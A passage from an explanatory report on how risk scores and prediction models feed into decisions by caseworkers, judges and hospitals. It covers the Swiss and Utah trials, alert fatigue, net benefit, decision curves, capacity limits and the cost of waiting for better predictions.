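Caseworkers have also chosen poorly where researchers have estimated the effects of different actions. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) cites two earlier studies in which caseworkers were no more successful at assigning unemployed people to programmes than random allocation would have been.

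Caseworkers may struggle to choose the programme that most improves a client's employment, partly because they advise a limited number of people and often lose track of them once they leave the office. This makes it hard to learn which programme worked for whom. Some caseworkers also had other aims. When Swiss caseworkers were asked about their main goal for clients with few qualifications, about 40% chose improving the client's personal situation, 35% long-run reintegration into work, and 25% rapid reintegration, which is what the law emphasises. A caseworker who assigns a course to help a client feel less anxious may look incompetent in a study that measures only months of employment.

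### The Swiss recommendations that caseworkers ignored

To test whether better information would help, Behncke and colleagues gave caseworkers in Swiss employment offices in 2005 a prediction for every client under every available kind of programme. These predictions, estimated from the records of about 460,000 earlier jobseekers, were much more than a risk score and close to what the benefit rule needs. For one client, the screen might show the following.

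| If the client starts this now | Expected months in stable work over the next year |
|---|---|
| No programme | 6.7 |
| Computer training | 6.1 |
| Further training in the client's occupation | 5.7 |
| Language training | 4.1 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job search or personality course | 2.7 |

The system marked the options that were statistically better than the rest, in this case no programme and computer training, and updated its predictions every two weeks. The caseworkers had an hour's introduction and could still choose any option.

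The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the recommendations and left 137 without it. They also calculated recommendations for the second group's clients but didn't show them to anyone, to see how often caseworkers would make the recommended choice without being prompted. Within 90 days, caseworkers in both groups had assigned the top recommendation to 12% of their clients, about the same rate as choosing at random among the six to eight options. Under a looser definition, which accepted any of the options marked as best, the rate was 29% in both groups.

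Caseworkers looked up predictions for only 37% of the clients who had them, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. The study also found no sign that seeing a prediction made caseworkers more likely to follow it. These results exclude two offices in Geneva, where caseworkers hardly used the system.

Because the caseworkers' choices didn't change, the experiment can't show whether the recommendations were any good. Behncke and colleagues think the caseworkers either trusted their own experience more or saw the system as a threat to their independence. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that, in reforms generally, front-line staff who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it. Canada spent years building a comparable system but dropped it before a field trial, partly because staff feared for their jobs.

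An employment service could make the recommendations binding, but then caseworkers couldn't use what they know about a client's motivation or personality, and might lose interest in the work. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the recommendations during a trial, which would at least show whether the recommendations work.

### Judges who saw a score and judges who didn't

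Judges in Utah responded slightly to a risk score in a trial by Imai and colleagues, who also used the trial's data in their work on triage scores. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risk of missing court and of a new arrest. A local set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers assigned defendants at random, so the same judges saw the assessment for some defendants and not for others. Defendants stayed in the same group if they were arrested again.

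Judges also read the charges and a short sworn statement, usually by the arresting officer, and could search criminal records online, so they had information that the score didn't use.

Judges were much stricter than the tool, which recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of defendants. Without seeing the recommendation, judges released 18% of all defendants, and with it they released 24%. The table splits these decisions by what the tool recommended. The percentages here are calculated from the paper's figures, which are shares of all cases.

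| Tool's recommendation | Released, judge didn't see it | Released, judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20% | 28% |
| Don't release | 15% | 16% |

Without seeing the tool's advice, judges imposed bail on about 80% of the people it would have released. Seeing the advice lowered this only to about 72%. When the tool advised against release, seeing the advice made almost no difference.

It is hard to tell whether the judges were right to overrule the tool. Among defendants the tool would have released but whose judges did not see its advice, 14.0% of those given bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released. Perhaps the judges noticed signs of risk in the officers' statements. But bail can itself lead to more crime, for example if someone loses a job because of it, and defendants can't be rearrested while they are in jail. Even with good estimates of all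 this, the answer would depend, as with triage scores, on how much harm one assigns to bail.

### How the design of a trial can change the response

In Utah, a judge saw the assessment for about half the defendants. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that judges might not pay the same attention to an assessment if a court adopted it for everyone, and that trials can therefore measure the wrong effect.

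The standard analysis assumes that showing a judge one defendant's score doesn't affect what the judge decides about another defendant. Raji and Liu describe three ways in which it could:

- **Exposure.** Judges want to be consistent, so they may ignore a score that they see only occasionally and use one that they see all the time.
- **Capacity.** Judges who see many high-risk scores may stop responding to them.
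- **Low trust.** Judges who see the tool make mistakes may stop believing it.

Let J be the probability that a judge follows a recommendation they disagree with. In the exposure model, J = b + a × s, where b is the judge's basic responsiveness, s is the share of past cases in which the judge saw a score, and a is how strongly that share affects J. In the capacity model, J = b − a × h, where h is the share of past cases in which the judge saw a high-risk score. If always following the tool would lead judges to impose bail on ρ more defendants than they do now, showing them the tool leads them to impose bail on J × ρ more.

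As a made-up example, suppose ρ is 20 percentage points, a is 0.4, and half of all scores are high-risk. Let b be 0.3 in the exposure model and 0.5 in the capacity model. The table compares a trial in which every judge sees scores for half their cases with one in which some judges see scores for all their cases and others see none.

| Model | Measured effect if judges see half the scores | Measured effect if some judges see all and others none |
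|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.5 × 20 = 10 points | 0.7 × 20 = 14 points |
| Capacity | 0.4 × 20 = 8 points | 0.3 × 20 = 6 points |

In general, the difference between the two designs is aρ/2 in the exposure model and −aργ/2 in the capacity model, where γ is the share of scores that are high-risk. To predict the effect of adopting the tool for everyone, a court needs the estimates in the right-hand column. Randomising by case gives the estimates in the left-hand column, which are too low if exposure matters most and too high if capacity does.

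Raji and Liu also ran simulations with data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw scores only for even-numbered cases. They divided the cases among imaginary judges who behaved according to the three models. Changing how the scores were spread across judges altered the measured effect by as much as tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The researchers wrote the judges' behaviour into the simulations, so the results show how large the error could be if the models are right, but not whether real judges behave this way. Some laboratory research suggests that capacity has the opposite effect, with busy people relying on algorithms more.

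The Dane County researchers tested whether one case affected the next and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu point out that the test shuffled the order of the cases but didn't change the share that came with a score, so it couldn't have detected the kind of influence they describe.

The solution is to randomise decision-makers as well as cases, ideally with different shares of cases scored. Behncke and colleagues randomised caseworkers for much the same reason: they expected that a caseworker with predictions for only some clients would take them less seriously, or would apply what they learned to the others. The drawback is that there are fewer decision-makers than cases to randomise. The Swiss trial had more than 35,000 jobseekers but only 283 randomised caseworkers, and a court with one judge can't randomise judges at all. Decision-makers may also not respond even when they have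 predictions for all their cases, as happened with the Swiss caseworkers.

### Who hears about a score, and what they can do

An institution can influence how people respond to a score by deciding who sees it, in what form, and what they can do next. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews how hospitals have done this since 2010 and finds five main arrangements.

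| Arrangement | What staff see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | A window they must deal with before continuing | A nurse gets a warning about possible sepsis |
| Passive display | A score on a chart or dashboard, which they can look at when they like | Nurses on an emergency response team watch a sepsis dashboard |
| Worklist | A ranked list of patients above a threshold | Pharmacists start with the patients most at risk of harm from their drugs |
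| Order set | An alert with a link to ready-made orders | A doctor ticks a box to open the standard sepsis orders |
| Team page | A message that calls several people to the patient | A nurse pages a doctor, a pharmacist and the nurse in charge |

A passive display doesn't interrupt anyone, but staff can easily miss it. An alert is hard to miss, but staff can easily resent it. A team page does the most to get the action done, because it brings together the people who can prescribe, prepare and give an antibiotic. In one surgical intensive care unit, the time from septic shock to the first antibiotic fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6 after the hospital introduced such a page. The study was small and used only earlier patients for comparison.

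Timing a warning is harder with a model than with a simple rule. Duke University's sepsis model updates its predictions every five minutes and can flag a patient a median of five hours before the illness is clinically apparent. Someone has to decide when a rising risk justifies a warning and what a nurse should do for a patient who doesn't look ill yet. Amusa and colleagues found that studies often leave out the threshold, how often the score updates, and what the screen looks like, so another hospital couldn't copy the setup even if it worked.

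Sometimes staff accept a warning but cannot act on it. Duke also used a model to list patients who were likely to return to hospital after discharge, and staff discussed the list with case managers. They could intervene for only about a quarter of the flagged patients because they lacked the resources or a clear course of action for the rest.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false or useless warnings start to dismiss all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. At two Duke hospitals, an early warning score based on vital signs triggered 175,357 alerts, including more than 100 in a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the system had no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

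The Epic Sepsis Model became the best-known case in 2021, when researchers outside the company tested it. Liu and colleagues report that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it produced alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. If 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model would flag 180 patients, of whom about 23 would have sepsis, so staff would have to assess roughly eight people to find one case. Amusa and colleagues report that sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic and that one model was temporarily switched off.

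Epic later updated the model, and Yang and colleagues' figures show that the new version ranks patients much better. The University of California, San Diego, used its own sepsis model, COMPOSER, which sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses responded promptly to nearly all of them and usually accepted them. With so few alerts, a nurse can take each one seriously.

Finding more people at risk can also make each warning less useful. Parkland Health, a public hospital system in Dallas, had an alert that encouraged doctors to consider PrEP, medication that prevents HIV infection. At first it appeared only for patients who had recently tested positive for a bacterial sexually transmitted infection. In April 2022 Parkland added a model that also triggered the alert for patients with a high predicted risk of HIV. Both versions came with a prescribing guide and ready-made orders.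 *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis* (Romero, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two.

| | Infection test only (21 months) | With the model (3 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 678 | 1,666 |
| PrEP prescriptions | 31 | 11 |
| Prescriptions per month | 1.48 | 3.67 |
| Share of flagged patients who got a prescription | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Share of flagged patients not offered PrEP | 68% | 92% |

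Monthly prescriptions more than doubled, as Romero and colleagues emphasise, but doctors went from writing one prescription for every 22 flagged patients to one for every 151. Even the increase is uncertain, because the comparison rests on 11 prescriptions in three months and Parkland was also training its doctors in sexual health. One possible reason for the low yield is that a positive test gives a doctor an obvious reason to raise the subject, while a high score from a model with 26 inputs doesn't. If so, the score identified more people but made it harder for doctors to start that conversation.

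### Predicting the treatment as well as the danger

Developers could try to predict which treatment the patient needs, instead of relying on doctors to work out what a warning means. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, did this for patients on general wards in four US health systems.

Researchers started with an existing early warning score, which predicts cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death, and selected patients whose scores had reached the top 5%. Doctors read the records of 3,995 of these hospital stays. In 1,515 (38%), the warning was a false alarm, caused for example by a patient's heart rate rising as they got out of bed. For the other 2,480, the doctors recorded which treatments were lifesaving. The researchers trained models on data from three health systems to predict the need for each of the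 ten most common treatments, and tested them on 622 patients in a fourth.

Patients with the same warning needed different treatments. Of the 622, 300 needed drugs against infection, 231 needed a rapid infusion of fluid, and 93 needed a diuretic, which makes the body get rid of fluid. A warning of deterioration brings a nurse to the bedside in all these cases but doesn't help anyone choose between giving fluid and removing it.

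The models predicted some needs much better than others. The average AUC across model types was 0.87 for drugs that correct the heart's rhythm and 0.82 for blood transfusions, but only 0.72 for fluid, 0.70 for diuretics and 0.66 for drugs that prevent clotting. Pulick and colleagues think the difference depends on what the records contain. An abnormal heart rate is in the data, but doctors often recognise excess fluid from a chest X-ray or by examining the patient, which gives them information the models lacked.

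The models might help most by speeding up treatment. Nearly all patients who needed drugs against infection eventually received them, and 72% had already received some before the warning. But only 12% of those who needed drugs to support their blood pressure or heart had received them by then, though 94% eventually did. The models were usually somewhat less accurate for patients who hadn't yet started the treatment, and the AUC for anticlotting drugs fell to 0.59.

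The models predict what expert reviewers would recommend, not how much a treatment improves survival. The reviewers also knew what happened after the warning, including how patients responded to treatment. Pulick and colleagues tested the models only on patients who really were deteriorating, whereas on a ward the models would also make recommendations for false alarms. They didn't compare the models with the doctors on duty, so it isn't known whether a doctor who saw the recommendations would choose better or start treatment sooner.

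## How much is a score worth when there is a threshold or a limit on help?

Staff who act on a warning score go to some patients who need help and some who don't, so a hospital has to decide whether reaching the first group is worth the time and harm that false alarms cause. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because the AUC doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is.

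Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to include those costs in 2006. Their measure, net benefit, counts the true positives (TP), meaning flagged people who would have the bad outcome without help. It then subtracts the false positives (FP), flagged people who wouldn't, after multiplying them by a weight that depends on the threshold, pₜ:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of people assessed.

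### What a threshold of 10% means

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have the bad outcome, and H the harm of treating someone who wouldn't. Treating a person with risk r does more good than harm on average when r × B > (1 − r) × H. At the threshold pₜ the two sides are equal, so pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = H/B, which is the weight in the formula. A doctor who treats everyone above 10% accepts up to nine unneeded treatments for each needed one.

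ADNEX is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%, but clinicians from different countries have suggested anything from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, while a 40% threshold means accepting three for every two.

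No calculation on past records can determine which of these values to use. Developers sometimes pick the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which implicitly sets it at the share of people who have the condition. In one group of 894 women, 49% had a malignant tumour. Using a 49% threshold would mean judging a needless advanced operation to be almost as bad as failing to operate fully on a cancer.

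### A ward with 1,000 patients

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and the threshold is 10%. A model flags 250 patients, and 80 of them are among the 100. Its net benefit is

80/1,000 − (170/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.080 − 0.019 = 0.061

This is as good as finding 61 of the 100 patients with no false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and so does treating everybody here, because 10% of patients deteriorate and the threshold is also 10%, so the 900 needless treatments cancel out the 100 useful ones.

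If doctors disagree about the threshold, researchers can calculate net benefit at each plausible value and plot the results as a decision curve. The table gives some points on the curve for this made-up model.

| Threshold | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 94 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 250 | 80 | 0.061 | 0 |
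| 20% | 130 | 62 | 0.045 | −0.125 |
| 40% | 70 | 44 | 0.027 | −0.500 |

At a 5% threshold, the model's net benefit is only slightly higher than that of treating everyone. At 10%, the model's net benefit is lower, but its advantage over treating everyone is much larger. So the useful comparison at each threshold is with either treating everyone or treating no one, whichever has the higher net benefit.

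Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, rearranges the formula to make these comparisons easier to understand:

NB = s/(1 − pₜ) × (event rate among the flagged − pₜ)

where s is the share of people the model flags. A model therefore beats treating no one when the flagged group's event rate is above the threshold. It beats treating everyone when the event rate in the unflagged group is below the threshold. On the ward, the rates are 32% among the flagged and 2.7% among the rest, so at a threshold of 10% the model passes both tests.

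Poor calibration can make a model fail either test. Suppose the threshold is 30%, and a model exaggerates everyone's risk so much that only 50 of the 200 patients it flags (25%) would deteriorate. The net benefit is then −0.014, and the hospital would do better to treat no one. If a model underestimates risk, patients who need treatment fall below the threshold, and the hospital might do better to treat everyone. This tends to happen when the threshold is low. A well-calibrated model avoids both problems, apart from chance variation.

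### When there are only 50 places

Treating all 250 flagged patients gives a net benefit of 0.061. If the hospital can treat only 50 of them, and staff pick them at random, they will reach about 16 patients who would deteriorate and 34 who wouldn't, and net benefit falls to 0.012.

Staff could use the scores to choose among the flagged patients. If 35 of the 50 patients with the highest scores would deteriorate, treating those 50 gives a net benefit of 0.033. This is nearly three times the net benefit of working through an unsorted list, but only about half of what the model would give with enough staff.

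Reporting a model's net benefit without a limit on places can therefore mislead, because the figure is accurate only if every alert leads to treatment. At Duke, staff could intervene for only about a quarter of the patients whom a model flagged as likely to return to hospital.

### How well the treatment works

The treatment effect enters net benefit only through B, and therefore through the threshold. The drug in the earlier example halves every patient's risk of death and has drawbacks as bad as a 10-point rise in that risk. Treating someone who would otherwise die gains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average, and treating anyone else loses 0.1. The threshold is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, the same as before. If the drug prevented only a quarter of deaths, the threshold would be 40%. A hospital that uses a conventional threshold without checking how well its own treatment works may be using the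 wrong one.

B must also be the same, on average, for everyone who would otherwise have the bad outcome. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) examines what happens when it isn't. If an intervention multiplies everyone's risk by the same number, ρ, it prevents (1 − ρ) × TP bad outcomes. On the ward, a treatment that halves risk (ρ = 0.5) would prevent 40 of the 100 deteriorations. If ρ is unknown but the same for everyone, a hospital can still compare two models. A model with 100 true positives would prevent 25% more bad outcomes than one with 80.

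Suppose 100 patients will deteriorate with or without treatment, and another 100 will deteriorate only if untreated. Of these 200, one model flags only the first group and another flags only the second. Both models have 100 true positives and 100 false negatives, so they would have the same net benefit if they also had the same number of false positives. But treating the flagged patients would prevent 100 deteriorations with the second model and none with the first.

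If we assume nothing about which patients respond to treatment, the number of true positives is only an upper limit on how many outcomes a model can prevent. Even this limit requires records from a period without the treatment, because patients whom the treatment saved would otherwise count as false positives.

### Scores that update every hour

Many hospital models produce a new score every hour or more often, which makes it harder to count true positives. The Advanced Alert Monitor estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours and updates its estimate hourly. Schuler and colleagues applied three counting methods to the same large set of hospital records, with a threshold of 4%.

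| What counts as an alert | Alerts | True positives | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour in which the score is above the threshold | 406,987 | 28,879 | 7% |
| A score above the threshold four hours after admission | 12,591 | 904 | 7% |
| A patient's first score above the threshold | 61,753 | 8,351 | 14% |

If researchers count every hour, a patient who stays above the threshold for the 12 hours before deteriorating can add 12 true positives, though staff could prevent only one deterioration. A real alert might also lead staff to treat the patient, whose later scores would then differ from those in the records. Using a single hour per patient avoids these problems, but it matches how a hospital would use the model only if the hospital runs it once per patient.

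Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only each patient's first alert. If the system sends no more alerts for a patient after the first, this count correctly estimates how many patients would trigger an alert and gives an upper limit on how many outcomes staff could prevent.

But the limit can be far above the real effect. To show this, the researchers simulated a trial with 1,000 "patients" per group, each a point drifting along a line. A point that drifted too far to the right had the bad outcome. The intervention pushed points to the left, but came too late for those already moving fast.

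| Alert threshold | Upper limit from past data | Outcomes prevented in the simulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 702 | 606 |
| 40% | 348 | 74 |
| 60% | 98 | 0 |
| 80% | 13 | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% halved true positives but cut prevented outcomes by almost 90%, probably because most of the later alerts came too late. At 80%, the trial's result exceeded the supposed limit, which can happen by chance when the numbers are small. The simulation is very simple, but hospitals face the same problem with sepsis models, which can be most accurate when there is least time to act.

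### Conversations about end-of-life care

In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) calculated how much a model's value depends on the staff who act on it. Stanford Hospital was planning to use a model that predicts death within 12 months to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation to record what care a patient would want if they became too ill to decide.

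An experienced palliative care nurse read each newly admitted patient's records and judged whether the patient's death within a year would be a surprise. If not, the researchers counted the patient as suitable for a conversation. About 29% of the 178 patients in the analysis were suitable, and the model's AUC was 0.86.

The researchers valued each conversation by its effect on health spending, using a randomised trial of palliative care consultations. After adjusting for inflation, they estimated that a conversation saved about $8,500 over the six months after discharge if the patient was suitable, and cost about $3,300 if not. With these figures, the threshold formula gives a cutoff of 28%, meaning a conversation would be offered to anyone with at least that chance of being suitable.

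They then simulated 5,000 days on the ward. In the best case, every suitable patient whom the model flagged had a conversation. The table shows the benefit under other conditions as a share of the best-case benefit.

| Conditions | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| 30% of suitable patients decline | Just under 75% |
| Staff have time for one suitable patient a day | Just under 50% |
| A conversation takes two days to complete, on average | About 75% |
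| A conversation takes four days to complete, on average | 62.5% |
| 10% decline, staff have time for three a day, and each takes two days | About 65% |
| The same, but an outpatient clinic reaches half of the patients staff missed | 76% |
| The same, but the clinic reaches all of them | 90.5% |

Because 57% of hospital stays lasted three days or less, many patients went home before staff could arrange a meeting with their families. At every level of hospital staffing, adding a clinic that reached half of the missed patients produced more benefit than adding enough staff for one more conversation a day.

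The simulation probably understates how much benefit is lost when there are few staff. It limited only the number of conversations with suitable patients, so unsuitable patients never took up a place. On the 1,000-patient ward, this would mean assuming that all 50 places went to patients who would deteriorate. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that spending is a poor substitute for the aim of these conversations, which is to give patients the care they want. They present the results as shares of the best case partly for this reason.

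### Models that inform several decisions

A doctor may use one risk score for several decisions. Someone with a high QRISK3 score, for example, might get statins, a lifestyle programme or more frequent check-ups, and each option has its own threshold. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) explains why the net benefits of these decisions can't simply be added together. Each is measured in true positives, but a true positive is worth more if the treatment is better.

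Suppose a model has a net benefit of 0.04 for statins and 0.06 for a lifestyle programme, and the programme does half as much good as statins for someone who would otherwise have a heart attack. The total net benefit is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07, in units of people correctly given statins.

The same problem affects the area under a decision curve, a common summary that researchers use to allow for patients who have different thresholds. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues describe a population in which half the people have a threshold of 10% for a decision that hardly matters to them, and the other half have a threshold of 11% for a life-or-death decision. An average that weights both thresholds equally is a poor measure of how useful the model is, because only the model's performance at 11% matters much.

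Their solution, continuous net benefit, gives every threshold a weight, ω:

NB = ∫ ω(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)] dt

where TP(t) and FP(t) are shares of the population at threshold t, and ω = 1/(1/B + 1/H). The weight is large only if both the benefit of a correct decision and the harm of a needless one are large. In preventing heart disease, needless treatment usually does little harm, so the weight depends mostly on H.

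Two standard measures of accuracy are special cases of continuous net benefit. If every threshold has the same weight, it ranks models in the same order as the likelihood, which developers maximise when they fit many ordinary models. If ω = t(1 − t), it ranks them in the same order as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. That weighting favours thresholds near 50%, but most medical thresholds are much closer to 0 or 100%. Choosing better weights takes judgement, and the researchers chose theirs for a heart disease example after talking to a clinician.

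### Training a model to maximise net benefit

In 2025 Vickers and colleagues suggested that developers might build more useful models if they maximised net benefit during training instead of only measuring it afterwards. Chi and Birbil tried this with scorecards in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026). Their method searches for a small set of whole-number points that gives the highest total net benefit across several thresholds.

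One of their scorecards uses data on 150,000 people to predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within two years. A previous late payment adds 9 points, and using all available credit adds 10. Having at least eight loans and credit lines adds 1, being 52 or older subtracts 2, and having a property loan subtracts 1. A 40-year-old with a late payment who uses half of their credit, has few loans and has no property loan scores 14, for an estimated risk of 14%. An eighth loan would raise the score to 15 and the risk to 26.8%.

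Chi and Birbil compared their method with six others on eight public datasets, with subjects ranging from heart disease to poisonous mushrooms. Its net benefit was not significantly higher than that of any other method, including ordinary logistic regression. Their method was significantly better calibrated than two of the others, and its scorecards used fewer factors than logistic regression did.

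This is weak evidence against the idea, because the tests gave equal weight to thresholds from 0 to 90%. Training for net benefit might help more if a hospital used one threshold and the model had to be especially accurate near it. But a model trained this way still depends on the assumption that B is the same for everyone, because it learns only from outcomes, not from the effects of treatment.

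### A better model or more places?

On the ward with 50 places, treating the patients with the highest scores gave a net benefit of 0.033. With a perfect model, all 50 places would go to patients who would deteriorate, for a net benefit of 0.050. With the existing model and 100 places, staff might reach 54 such patients, for a net benefit of 0.049. So doubling the number of places would do almost as much good as making the predictions perfect.

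Juan Carlos Perdomo proposed a general way to make this comparison in 2024, the prediction-access ratio:

PAR = gain from expanding access a little / gain from improving predictions a little

If the ratio is 2, an institution should expand access unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the predictions. Perdomo's paper was theoretical and concerned total welfare when people benefit by different amounts.

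*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applies the ratio to agencies that can screen a share α of the population and want to find the worst-off share β. The value of an agency's system is the proportion of the worst-off people whom it screens. Unlike net benefit, this measure subtracts nothing for screening people who turn out not to need help.

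The quality of the predictions is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that they explain. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves, the value is

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); R)/β

where R is the square root of R², Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a position on the bell curve, and Φ₂ gives the chance that a person is below both cut-offs.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of people, can screen 20%, and has predictions with an R² of 0.25. By the formula, it finds about 44% of them. Screening 30% would raise that to about 58%, while increasing R² to 0.35 instead would raise it to about 49%. The ratio of the first gain to the second is about 2.5 before rounding.

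For small improvements of equal size, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that the ratio is at least 1 under either of these sets of conditions:

- R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the agency wants to find between 3% and 50% of people, and it can't screen more people than it wants to find.
- R² is between 0.2 and 0.5, the agency wants to find at least 15% of people, and it can screen up to half the population.

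They argue that most existing programmes are in this range. The ratio becomes very large if an agency can screen only a tiny share of the people it wants to find. Almost everyone at the very top of its list is then in real need, so a better model can hardly improve the selection, but screening one more person will almost certainly find someone else in need.

Prediction is worth most in two situations. The first is when the agency has been choosing people almost at random and can screen a reasonable number of them, in which case even a weak model helps a great deal. The second is when R² is close to 1, which few social programmes achieve, and the agency can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find, because it then misses someone only when a place goes to the wrong person.

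### German jobseekers

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested these results on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model to predict how long each new period of unemployment would last. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of the periods lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

An employment office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. Screening 25% would find 56%, and finding three-quarters would require screening about 40%. With perfect predictions, the office could find them all by screening 15%. As in the theory, screening more people usually helped more than improving the model by the same number of points.

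The researchers also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. It reduced the value of the system by only 1 to 8%, and an office could make up the difference by screening slightly more people. Caseworkers could also understand it, which might matter because Swiss caseworkers rarely followed a more complex system.

These comparisons depend on costs, because a point of R² and a point of screening capacity can cost different amounts. Raising R² from 0.15 to 0.25 may be impossible, or it may only require linking to another agency's records. When the researchers assumed that an improvement in prediction cost a quarter as much as an equal improvement in capacity, prediction became the better investment in more cases. Expanding access was still better when capacity was very small.

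The value also counts everyone the score finds, whether or not the programme helps them. If the programme works better for some people than for others, an office could improve results by changing whom it selects. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) found this in a small simulation that kept accuracy the same.

### Choosing neighbourhoods instead of people

Collecting data about individuals uses money that an agency could spend on help. Suppose a charity works in five neighbourhoods with 1,000 people each. A grant costs $100, and 2,000 of the 5,000 people need one. The charity could spend $8 per person ($40,000 in total) to identify them. It could instead give grants to everyone in the poorest neighbourhoods.

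The table gives the number of grants that reach people in need. In the unequal case, the shares of people in need are 75%, 50%, 35%, 25% and 15%. In the equal case, the share is 40% everywhere.

| Budget | Individual data | Whole neighbourhoods, unequal | Whole neighbourhoods, equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 600 | 750 | 400 |
| $200,000 | 1,600 | 1,250 | 800 |

With the smaller budget, the charity does better without individual data if the neighbourhoods are unequal, because an address then predicts need well. With the larger budget, the cost of the data matters less, and the charity would also have to work in neighbourhoods where fewer people need help.

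Ali Shirali and colleagues studied this choice in a 2024 paper. According to the summary in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026), choosing individuals works better than choosing groups only if inequality between groups is low and the budget is high. Jacobsen and Kohli extend the model to include the cost of data and a requirement to keep data private. They find that choosing groups is also more efficient if data are expensive, average welfare is low, or individual need is hard to predict. The privacy requirement makes little difference to which method is better.

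Both papers assume that help raises everyone's welfare by the same amount, up to a maximum. There would be more reason to choose individuals rather than whole neighbourhoods if a programme worked much better for some people than for others in the same neighbourhood.

### The cost of waiting for a better prediction

Institutions can often improve a prediction by waiting. A college knows more about its students after two terms than on their first day, but by then some of the students it most wants to help will have left.

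Suppose 10 of 100 students have a 50% chance of leaving each term, and the other 90 have a 5% chance. The college wants students to stay for four terms, and it has 10 places on a programme that always prevents a student from leaving. At the start, its records are poor, and it gives 6 places to high-risk students and 4 to others. This prevents about 6.4 departures. If the college waits two terms, it can identify every high-risk student, but on average only 2.5 of them are still there, so it prevents only about 2.6 departures.

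*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) analyses a model in which each person has a fixed chance of dropping out in each period. An institution learns more about each person over time, but its ranking of those who remain can get worse, because the people at very high risk are the easiest to tell apart and tend to leave first. The people who stay are more alike and so harder to rank. This effect is stronger when risks vary more between people.

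Inequality is therefore a reason to act early, and so is a large budget, because an institution that can help many people can be less precise about whom it chooses. The researchers also simulated an institution that could spread its budget over time, using school dropout data from a US study that began in 1988. The best plan was again to spend earlier when the budget was larger.

For help that always works, they prove that waiting beyond a certain time, t*, can't improve the result:

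t* = T/2 + (G/4 + (γ + 1/γ)/4 + 1) × ((γ + 1) ln(N/B) + 1)

T is the number of periods, N is the number of people, and B is now the number of places. G falls as inequality rises, and γ, which is above 1, describes how often people show signs of trouble before they drop out. Shirali and colleagues conclude that an institution rarely needs to wait past the halfway point.

The formula supports that conclusion only for long programmes. If there are places for a tenth of the people, the second part of the formula is more than 8 periods even when inequality is greatest. In a ten-period programme, t* would fall after the end, so the theorem wouldn't rule out any waiting time. It starts to rule some out when the programme lasts about 17 periods.

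The model also assumes that the people at highest risk gain most from help, which follows if the help always works. The advising programme that produced significant gains at only one of eleven colleges did not always work. If a programme does little for students at the highest risk, as was the case with the reminders about financial aid, a college loses less by waiting, because it couldn't have prevented many of the early departures.

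## Can actionability itself be measured?

Net benefit depends on a threshold and on how well the treatment works, and a team may know neither early in building a model. Ehrmann and colleagues proposed a measure for this stage. They wanted to compare a model with what clinicians can already do. They suggested that a model helps clinicians decide by making them less uncertain, and cited research linking uncertainty to delayed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and harm to patients.

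### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely answers have 2 bits, and a certain answer has none.

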